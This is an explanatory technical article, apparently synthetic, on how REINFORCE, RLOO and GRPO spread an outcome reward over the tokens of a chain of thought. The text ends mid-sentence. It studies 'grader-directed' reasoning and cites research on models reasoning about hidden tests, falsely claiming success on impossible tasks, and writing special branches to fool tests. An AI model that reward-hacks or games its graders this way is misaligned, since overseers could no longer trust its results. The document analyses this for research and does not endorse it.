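# How outcome-based policy gradients assign credit to individual reasoning tokens

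## How outcome-based training works, and what a grader-directed sentence is

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can score. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer. A program scores the answer, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable and attempts like the failed ones less probable. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

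The score depends only on the result, but the parameter update affects the probability of every word the model wrote to reach it, including the plan, the false starts, and sometimes a remark about how the work will be checked. Whether training makes such remarks more common depends on how the method turns one score into an adjustment for each word.

### The training loop

A language model is a probability distribution over the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The prompt plus all tokens written so far make up the *prefix*, and the next token can depend on nothing else. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response,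 the prefix at position $t$ is $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives the next token the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

A *rollout* is one complete sampled response to a prompt, including the reasoning and the answer. The program draws tokens at random, so the same prompt yields different rollouts. Often some succeed and others fail, and training depends on that variation.

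In each round, the current model produces one or more rollouts for every prompt in a batch. A *grader* then scores the rollouts. The grader may be a set of software tests, a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human judgments. The optimizer updates the model's parameters based on these scores, and the next round samples from the updated model. When a program does the grading, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The grader runs three checks on the code and gives a reward of 1 if all three pass and 0 if any fails.

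Real graders can be more elaborate. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks with eight rollouts per prompt. The model could read the specification but not the tests for the behavior it had to add. A rollout that satisfied 3 of 12 requested checks earned a reward of 0.25, while one that satisfied all 12 but broke one existing behavior earned 0.

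These are all *outcome rewards*, meaning a single score $R$ that is given after the rollout ends and is based on the result, not the reasoning. Some developers deliberately leave the reasoning unscored. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded only the model's actions, because rewarding the reasoning risks teaching a model to trick whatever grades the reasoning. The chain of thought still changes without being scored, because its tokens are part of the rollout and the update applies to the whole rollout.

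To see how, take the simplest update rule, REINFORCE. It starts by comparing the reward with what one should have expected. The *baseline* $b$ is the expected reward, and the *advantage* is the reward minus the baseline, $A = R - b$. Suppose the model passes a certain task half the time, so that $b = 0.5$. A passing rollout then has an advantage of $+0.5$ and a failing one $-0.5$. On an easy task with a 90% pass rate, a pass is worth only $+0.1$ and a failure $-0.9$. The parameters then move by

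$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,(R - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that token $y_t$ becomes more probable after prefix $s_t$. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The probabilities at any position add up to 1, so whatever one token gains the others lose.

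The formula contains a sum because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Raising the probability of a whole response means raising the probabilities of its tokens, each given its own prefix, and the same factor $R - b$ multiplies every term. The sum includes only tokens that the model produced. For instance, in a coding task where the model runs commands, Mehta and colleagues excluded the commands' output from the update.

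### One score for thousands of tokens

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines *credit assignment* as the problem of determining which actions are responsible for the observed rewards. A language model's actions are tokens, and outcome-based training gives a single reward at the end of each rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts a typical rollout at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

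It helps to say what perfect credit would look like. The *expected value* of a prefix is the average reward over all the ways the current model might continue from it:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t\right]$$

With a pass/fail reward, the value of a prefix is the probability that the rollout will pass, given what the model has written so far. At the start, where the prefix is only the prompt, this is the model's pass rate on the task, which is the natural baseline. The value rises and falls as the model writes. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats the change in value from one token to the next as the ideal measure of what that token contributed. The changes along a rollout add up to $R - V(s_1)$, the final reward minus the pass rate at the start. So the total credit for a rollout is fixed, and the open question is how to divide it among the tokens.

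Suppose a rollout starts at a value of 0.5. A good idea raises it to 0.8, an algebra slip lowers it to 0.1, and the wrong final answer takes it to 0. These changes of $+0.3$, $-0.7$ and $-0.1$ sum to $-0.5$. Ideal credit would reward the good idea and put most of the blame on the slip, but REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 multiplies every token's log-probability gradient by $-0.5$, including the tokens that express the good idea.

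The same thing happens when a rollout succeeds. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end and is undiscounted. GRPO is a widely used method that takes its baseline from several rollouts on the same prompt. If one correct step in the middle earned the reward, the preamble and the filler get as much credit as that step. Li and colleagues add that when only a few tokens decide the outcome, the update at all the other positions is noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this an active research problem.

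The expected value of a prefix in the middle of a chain of thought has to be estimated, either by sampling many continuations from that point, which takes a lot of compute, or by training a second network to predict it, as PPO does. REINFORCE and GRPO do neither, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

The theorem establishes this uniformity only within a single rollout, but training uses very many. Training pushes a filler phrase's probability up when the phrase appears in a passing rollout and down when it appears in a failing one. The theorem does not establish the net effect of thousands of these pushes.

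### Sentences about the grader

A *grader-directed sentence* is a sentence in the reasoning about how the work will be checked, scored or overseen. Its tokens share the rollout's advantage with the other tokens. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) includes excerpts of such reasoning from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet gone through safety training. One test scenario gives the model a software problem that has no solution, to see whether it will submit code and falsely claim success. At one point the model considers whether "there could be hidden tests not visible that might verify other aspects". This kind of reasoning became more frequent over the part of o3's training that the paper covers.

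A sentence counts as grader-directed based only on its subject matter. It need not be correct about the grader, and the model need not act on it. The term is close to what Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Their term excludes cases where all the model's information about the grading comes from the task description. For example, if a prompt states that hidden tests will run and the model writes a sentence about what they might cover, that sentence is grader-directed but may not be metagaming.

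"Grader-directed" describes what a model writes, while two other terms describe what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses *reward-seeking* for a model that shapes its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards, and *reward hacking* for a particular strategy of maximizing reward. Either can occur without a grader-directed sentence. For example, a model may have picked up the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, and do it without mentioning reward. A model can also write at length about its grader and then do just what the user asked.

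A grader-directed sentence can therefore be part of an exploit or part of careful engineering. In the impossible coding task that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model considers whether the hidden tests would catch the method it used to get around the requirements. By contrast, one task that Mehta and colleagues examined required default parameter values to work in both anonymous and named functions. Before training, the model wrote code that handled only the anonymous form, tested only that form, and failed the hidden tests. After training, it began with the named example from the specification and then tried several other variants. They argue that when the grader is hidden, a model's own tests of the stated requirements are its best evidence about the checks that will determine its reward, and that "the advantage credits the testing along with the fix". They infer this from reading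 pairs of rollouts on tasks that the trained model newly solved, and did not measure the credit that any one sentence received. Still, a remark such as "the tests may try named functions too" could easily be an innocent part of that work.

The update cannot distinguish the honest use of a grader-directed sentence from the exploit. Suppose two rollouts are identical up to and including such a sentence. In one, the model then writes code that handles the case properly. In the other, it writes a special branch that returns whatever value a test is likely to check for. Both pass, so they have the same reward and the same advantage. The sentence's tokens also follow the same prefixes, so they contribute the same term to the gradient in both rollouts. The update depends on the reward, the baseline and the token probabilities, but not on what the sentence means or what it was for. Since both rollouts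 passed, training makes both continuations more probable.

### A running example

A small invented case makes it possible to follow one sentence through the whole process. The prompt asks for a function, and the grader runs hidden tests on it. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model writes a single response, with no tools and no second attempt. Partway through its reasoning, with the specification restated and the code not yet begun, it sometimes writes:

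> The hidden tests probably check empty input, so handle that.

The model writes the sentence in 10% of rollouts. It passes 70% of the time when it writes the sentence and 50% of the time when it doesn't.

The *branch point* is the position where the model either begins the sentence or writes something else. The *pass-rate gap* is the difference between the two pass rates, here 20 percentage points. Both rates are for rollouts that continue from the same prefix. If the rollouts were instead pooled from many different tasks, those with the sentence could pass more often simply because the sentence is more common on easy tasks or in rollouts that were already going well. Starting both branches from one prefix removes that explanation, because the rollouts are the same up to the branch point and only the random draw of the next token separates them. More generally, according to Zhang, if you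 restore the same state and run both alternatives from it under the same rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one over the other. Restoring the text is enough in the running example, where the prefix is the whole state, but not for an agent that works in a live environment, where files and web pages may have changed.

Part of the gap may come from the code the model writes after the sentence. A line that handles empty input is what passes the test, but this still counts as an effect of the sentence in the sense used here, because the sentence made that line more likely. The same would be true if the sentence led to an exploit that fooled the tests.

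Suppose the model now produces 1,000 rollouts from that prefix. About 100 contain the sentence, and 70 of those pass. In each of the 70, the tokens in the sentence get the same upward push as every other token in the rollout. Another 450 rollouts pass without the sentence, and some of the 70 would presumably have passed without it too. Does training strengthen the sentence because of what it does, or only because it was present?

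## What REINFORCE does to one sentence on average

On average, training makes the sentence more likely if it raises the pass rate. A single rollout doesn't show this, because all its tokens share one advantage. But the same prefix also produces rollouts without the sentence, and over many rollouts everything cancels except the difference the sentence makes to the pass rate. This cancellation happens because probabilities sum to one, and it is easiest to see in REINFORCE.

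### The update rule and its derivation

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE for neural networks whose units produce random outputs. After each trial, every unit receives the same reward and applies the update rule from the previous section to its own weights. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", where the three factors are respectively the step size, the reward minus the baseline, and the direction term.

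Williams also covered tasks in which the reward arrives only after many steps. For these, the method adds up the network's direction terms over all the steps, then multiplies the total by the final reward minus the baseline. Generating a language model's response is such a task, with one step per token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is why language-model researchers returned to such an old method.

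The rule follows from the goal of training, which is to raise the average reward on a prompt:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. Its gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, this expression isn't an average over the model's own responses, so sampling can't estimate it directly. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns it into one:

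$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Now a single rollout gives an unbiased estimate: take the gradient of its log-probability and multiply by its reward. The grader contributes only the number $R$, so it can be any program, and nobody has to differentiate it. Writing the log-probability of the response as a sum over its tokens gives

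$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Subtracting a baseline from $R$ and adding a step size gives the update rule above. Neither $R$ nor $b$ has an index $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The many-step version learned especially slowly in early simulations, which Williams attributed to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

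His theorems, however, concern the average update. If the step size is constant and the baseline doesn't depend on the network's outputs, the average update equals the step size times the gradient of the expected reward. This holds for the network as a whole, and working out what it implies for one token takes a little more work.

### The average push on one token

Take a fixed prefix $s$ and consider all the tokens $a$ that could come next. Their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradients of those probabilities add up to 0:

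$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The left side is the average gradient of the log-probability at this position. If training pushed up every sampled token with equal force, the pushes would cancel on average. Common tokens would get more pushes than rare ones, but each push takes probability away from the other tokens, and the two effects balance exactly.

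Therefore, any number that is the same for all possible next tokens cancels out of the average update. The baseline is such a number, so changing it affects how noisy the updates are but not their average.

The reward is different, because it can depend on the token. Write $sa$ for the prefix $s$ with token $a$ added. Among all rollouts that pass through $sa$, the average reward is $V(sa)$, the expected value of the longer prefix. The average contribution of this position to the update is therefore

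$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \big(V(sa) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Since a constant makes no difference, $V(s)$ can take the place of $b$:

$$= \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \big(V(sa) - V(s)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The difference $V(sa) - V(s)$, the value after the token minus the value before it, is the ideal credit from the previous section. So on average, REINFORCE's update is the same as if it had given each token its ideal credit, even though it applies one number to the whole rollout. Textbooks call this difference the *advantage function*, which is easy to confuse with the advantage $R - b$ of a particular rollout. The advantage function is what remains of $R - b$ after averaging over everything that could follow the token.

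One can also see the cancellation token by token. A rollout's reward minus the pass rate at the start equals the sum of the value changes at all its tokens, so the update for any one token mixes its own value change with those of the other tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the update in a similar way and calls the part that comes from other tokens "aliased credit". With value changes as the contributions, that part averages to zero, which leaves only the token's own value change. The changes at earlier tokens are fixed before the model draws the current one, so they act as constants and drop out of the average update. The changes at later tokens average to zero whichever token the model draws, because the value of a prefix is already an average over everything that may follow.

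To put a size on the push, it helps to look at the *logits*, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Each possible next token has a logit $z_a$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

When the model draws token $a$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z_a$ is $1 - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. When it draws any other token, the gradient with respect to $z_a$ is $-\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Putting these into the average, and using the fact that the value changes weighted by their probabilities sum to zero, gives

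$$\text{average push on } z_a = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \big(V(sa) - V(s)\big)$$

The expected push on a token's logit, per unit of step size and per rollout that reaches the prefix, is the token's probability times its advantage, which is the value after the token minus the value before it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this formula as a lemma, with another factor for how often the model reaches the state. The lemma treats each state's logits as separate parameters. In a neural network, logits at different states share parameters, so a push at one prefix also moves logits at others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product of probability and advantage to work out how far such pushes spread in game-playing agents.

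The formula implies that a decisive token gets the same expected push as it would under perfect credit, as long as the update is a plain sum over tokens. Li and colleagues write that if only $k$ of $T$ tokens are responsible for the outcome, the signal at those tokens shrinks by a factor of $k/T$, but with such an update it doesn't shrink on average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* concludes that GRPO gives no credit within a rollout. This is true of each rollout taken alone, but not of the combined effect of many rollouts from one prefix. The paper's own derivation shows this when it equates the return minus the value of the state with the true advantage in expectation.

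The main drawback of uniform credit is noise. A token that contributes nothing gets an average push of zero, but in any one rollout the full advantage still pushes it up or down. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* notes that in long responses the variance of the whole advantage can be much larger than the variance of one token's contribution.

### Why this credit is causal

Williams described REINFORCE as measuring the correlation between variations in a unit's behavior and variations in the network's performance. This correlation is much better evidence of causation than most correlations, which may come from a third factor that affects both variables. Rollouts that continue from the same prefix differ only because of random sampling, so each one is a small randomized experiment in which the token is the treatment and the reward is the outcome.

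Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) formalize the connection in *Direct Advantage Estimation*. They start from the Neyman-Rubin model, a standard statistical framework that defines the effect of a treatment as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome with an alternative. Because an agent with many possible actions has no single obvious alternative, they compare each action's outcome with the average outcome over the agent's own choices in that state. When the outcome is the total reward, this effect is exactly the advantage function. They don't need to adjust for confounders because they assume that the agent observes the whole state, and they expect that hidden information would require more sophisticated methods. A language model that writes one response without tools satisfies their assumption, since the prefix is the whole state.

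The effect depends on the current model, because the value of a prefix depends on what the model would write next. The same sentence can help one version of a model and do nothing for a later version that always handles empty input anyway. Pan and colleagues checked how fast such effects change by training an agent on a simplified version of Breakout. From one update to the next, the advantages changed less than the expected returns did. The researchers also warn that this stability can fail when the environment is "tree-like", with each action leading into its own branch. Text has this structure, because two responses that differ in one token never reach the same prefix again. So there is little reason to expect a sentence's pass-rate gap to stay constant over a training run.

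A correct average push at each prefix also doesn't guarantee that the network learns why a token helped. An agent's own habits can make an irrelevant feature of its surroundings a reliable sign of reward, a problem known as policy confounding. *Breaking Habits* (2025) argues that the advantage function can reduce this problem but doesn't guarantee truly causal representations. Its experiments used environments built to expose the problem, and it draws no conclusions about larger ones. A language model could similarly learn to write a helpful sentence in places where it doesn't help, because the places where it did help shared some irrelevant feature.

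### The running example in numbers

In the running example, the sentence has a frequency of 10%, and the pass rates are 70% with it and 50% without it. The value at the branch point is the weighted average of the two pass rates, which serves as the baseline:

$$b = 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.52$$

The average advantage is then $0.70 - 0.52 = +0.18$ for rollouts with the sentence and $0.50 - 0.52 = -0.02$ for rollouts without it. We can simplify the arithmetic by treating the branch point as a choice between beginning the sentence and not beginning it, with a single logit that determines the probability $p$ of beginning it. Williams also worked out this case. The direction term is $1 - p$ when the model begins the sentence and $-p$ when it doesn't. Here $p = 0.1$, so the two values are $0.9$ and $-0.1$.

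The 1,000 rollouts from the previous section fall into four groups:

| Rollouts | Number | Advantage | Direction term | Total push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence, pass | 70 | +0.48 | +0.9 | +30.24 |
| With the sentence, fail | 30 | −0.52 | +0.9 | −14.04 |
| Without it, pass | 450 | +0.48 | −0.1 | −21.60 |
| Without it, fail | 450 | −0.52 | −0.1 | +23.40 |
| All | 1,000 | | | +18.00 |

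The average update is 0.018 per rollout. The 450 passes without the sentence lower its probability by making the alternative more probable, but the 450 failures without it raise its probability slightly more. Most of the gain comes from the 100 rollouts that contain the sentence, where 70 passes outweigh 30 failures. About 50 of those 100 rollouts would have passed without it, and their credit cancels out in the total.

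For any frequency $p$ and any two pass rates, the same sum comes to

$$\text{average push} = p(1-p)\,\big(V_{\text{with}} - V_{\text{without}}\big)$$

which is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.018$. The baseline has disappeared from the formula. With a baseline of 0, every failing rollout has an advantage of zero and every pass gets pushed up, yet the average is the same: $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.018$. The formula also agrees with the general one, because the value change from beginning the sentence is $(1-p)$ times the pass-rate gap, or 0.18, and 0.18 times the probability of 0.1 is again 0.018.

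Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the push depends heavily on how common the sentence already is. The table keeps the two pass rates fixed and varies the sentence's frequency.

| Frequency of the sentence | Value at the branch point | Average advantage with the sentence | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5002 | +0.1998 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.52 | +0.18 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.050 |
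| 90% | 0.68 | +0.02 | 0.018 |
| 99% | 0.698 | +0.002 | 0.002 |

A rare sentence gets nearly the full 20 points of credit whenever it appears, but it appears so seldom that its average push at a frequency of 0.1% is only a ninetieth of what it is at 10%. A very common sentence earns little credit each time because the baseline already includes its benefit. At 90%, most of the push toward the sentence comes from the penalty on rollouts that leave it out, whose average advantage is −0.18. The sentence's frequency therefore grows slowly at first, fastest when the model writes it about half the time, and slowly again near 100%.

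If the pass-rate gap is zero, the average push is zero however often the model writes the sentence, even if the sentence appears mostly in successful rollouts. Suppose that on another task half the rollouts begin with a sound plan and pass 90% of the time, while the rest begin with a poor plan and pass 20% of the time. The model adds "That should cover what the tests look for" in 80% of rollouts after a sound plan and 5% after a poor one. The remark changes nothing about the code, so the pass-rate gap is zero after either plan. Pooling all the rollouts would misleadingly suggest that the remark helps, because those with it pass 86% of the time and those without it 32%.

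On average, the update gives the remark no credit. The overall pass rate is 55%, so after a sound plan the average advantage is $+0.35$ both with and without the remark. The rollouts with the remark push its logit up by $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.056$, and the rollouts without it push the logit down by $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.056$. The update credits the plan instead, at the earlier point where the model chose it.

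The remark may still become more common. Suppose training raises the share of sound plans from 50% to 90%, and after each kind of plan the model still makes the remark as often as before. The remark then goes from 42.5% of rollouts to 72.5%. So a rise in the number of grader-directed sentences isn't enough to show that training credited them. They may follow from other things that training did credit.

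### Where in the sentence the push lands

The sentence's tokens share one advantage in any given rollout, but their logits move by very different amounts. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that, in a single-sample update, the logit of a sampled token with probability $P$ moves by the step size times $(1 - P)$ times the advantage. The factor $(1 - P)$ is 0.9 for a token sampled with probability 0.1 at a branch point, but only 0.01 for a token the model was 99% certain to write.

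Most words after the start of a sentence are of this kind. Once the model has written "The hidden tests probably", a verb such as "check" is very likely to follow. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is typical of pretrained and fine-tuned language models. Such a model has a large vocabulary, but at each step it concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

The average push on a later word is smaller still, because only rollouts that have begun the sentence reach that word. Suppose the second word is 99% certain and, generously, that writing a different word there would lower the pass rate by the same 20 points. Averaged over all rollouts from the branch point, the push on its logit is $0.1 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.2$, or about 0.0002. The push at the branch point is about 90 times larger. On average, training mostly changes how often the model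 begins the sentence and has little effect on how the sentence continues.

In real text the branch may extend over a few tokens, since many different sentences start with "The". If the model writes "The" 40% of the time at this point and continues with "hidden tests" in a quarter of those cases, the sentence still has a frequency of 10%. The value is 0.55 after "The" and 0.70 after "hidden". The total value change of $+0.18$ divides into $+0.03$ for "The" and $+0.15$ for "hidden", and the average pushes on their logits are 0.012 and 0.015. "The" becomes a little more probable even though it has nothing to do with tests.

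Later choices also get credit. Suppose that after the sentence the model writes the check for empty input 80% of the time, and that it passes 80% of the time with the check and 30% without it. The overall pass rate after the sentence is still 70%. Beginning the sentence gets credit for the rise from 52% to 70%, and writing the check gets credit for the further rise from 70% to 80%. If the model always wrote the check after the sentence, the sentence would get credit for the whole benefit, because there would be no later choice to credit.

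### A baseline from the other rollouts

The derivation allows any baseline that doesn't depend on the token being credited, though it may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens (*The Optimal Token Baseline*, 2026). Nobody knows the true pass rate on a prompt, so training has to estimate it. Williams already considered using a running average of past rewards, which takes little compute. It works poorly when prompts differ a lot in difficulty, because every prompt gets the same baseline.

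A better estimate comes from sampling several rollouts on the same prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models a method that Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). With $K$ rollouts, the baseline for each one is the average reward of the other $K - 1$:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If one of four rollouts passes, that rollout has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of $+1$. Each failing rollout has a baseline of $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and an advantage of $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. The model draws the rollouts independently, so the tokens in one rollout are independent of the rewards of the other three. The baseline therefore acts as a constant, and the average push is the same as derived above.

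Averaging over all $K$ rewards, including the rollout's own, breaks that independence. *The Optimal Token Baseline* describes the resulting bias as negligible and of order $1/K$. An identity in Lambert's textbook makes it easy to see why it does so little harm:

$$A_i = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j\right)$$

Using the full average as the baseline only multiplies every advantage by $(K-1)/K$. With eight rollouts, the average update points in the same direction and is seven-eighths as long.

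RLOO's baseline estimates the pass rate at the start of the response, given only the prompt. The value at the branch point may be higher or lower, depending on how well the rollout was going. This difference doesn't change the average push, so there is no need to locate the branch point or estimate its value.

The simple method also performs well in some settings. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama and Pythia models on summarization and dialogue, with a reward model as the grader. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO also beat PPO. These were tests on human preferences, so they don't show how the methods compare on long reasoning with a pass/fail grader.

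### What the result assumes

The proof makes specific assumptions about the token weights, the source of the rollouts and the number of rollouts, and real training recipes violate each one.

This assumes the update is an unweighted sum over tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares methods using a general form that divides each rollout's sum by its number of tokens. That number depends on how the rollout continues after a given token, so the divisor can't be factored out of the average like a constant.

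The rollouts must also be *on-policy*, meaning they come from the model being updated. The cancellation works because the probabilities that generate the tokens are the ones that appear in the gradient. Training systems often generate a large batch of rollouts and then make several updates from it, so after the first update the samples come from an older model. The standard remedy is to weight each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Weighting whole responses keeps the average correct, but according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the ratio can span several orders of magnitude over a long agentic rollout, which makes the updates extremely noisy.

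Weighting each token by its own ratio is much more stable, and it changes what the training optimizes. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the token-level version is a first-order approximation. If the ratio at each token is $1 + \delta_t$, the ratio for the whole response is a product, and the approximation replaces it with a sum:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

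This approximation is accurate when the two models are close. In an extreme case, where each of 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more probable, the sum is 11 and the product is about 22,000. *Baselines and Score Centering* adds that the token-level update guarantees an improvement only over the model that generated the samples, so the updated model can be worse than it was just before the update.

Finally, the result is about exact averages, but a training run has only a finite number of rollouts. Williams pointed to a simple two-action learner that always moves toward the better action on average but can still settle permanently on the worse one, much as a random walk that drifts right can end up at the left-hand wall.

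## How GRPO's comparison within a group sets the weight

Like RLOO, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from several rollouts on the same prompt. It then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, so the weight on a passing rollout depends on how many of the others passed. The same difference in pass rate between rollouts with and without a sentence can therefore produce a larger update to that sentence's probability on a hard prompt than on one of medium difficulty.

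### From a group of rewards to one weight

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO. The network that PPO trains to predict expected reward is typically about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when the grader scores only the finished response. GRPO does without it:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts on one prompt.
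2. The grader gives them rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. The optimizer subtracts the group's mean reward from each one.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's number as its advantage.

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

The original run sampled 64 rollouts per question and graded them with a learned reward model. The full objective also divides by each rollout's length, clips large changes in probability and penalizes drift from a reference model.

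With a pass/fail reward, only the number of passes $k$ matters. The mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so each pass gets $+\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For groups of eight:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
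| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which shrinks the +2.65 to +2.47.

When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines the advantage as zero in this case. According to Shen and colleagues, training software gets the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator or skipping the group. Either way, the model learns nothing from the sentences in those rollouts.

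Groups often give no signal because their answers are all correct or all wrong. If the pass rate on a prompt is $q$, this happens in a group of eight with probability $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using pass rates that other researchers had measured with Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of groups would give no signal with eight rollouts per problem, and 17% would still give none with 64.

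Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, as Vojnovic and Yun point out. Suppose a grader gives partial credit, as in Mehta and colleagues' coding tasks, and one rollout in eight earns 0.25 while the others earn 0. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned a perfect score. In groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards.

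Most of this design is still in use. Two recipes from late 2025, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep the group mean, the standard deviation and the single advantage per rollout, but drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reasoning Curriculum* follows DAPO, a popular variant that also discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. The division by the standard deviation is more contested. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and so does *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), although that paper still describes the division as standard. The division may matter little in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps reached an accuracy of 0.526 with standard GRPO. It reached 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs that omitted the division and used a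 constant in place of the rollout's length.

### Rare successes on hard prompts

A reward that is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $q(1-q)$. In a very large group, the mean is therefore close to $q$ and the standard deviation close to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO's average update on a prompt is then REINFORCE's average update multiplied by

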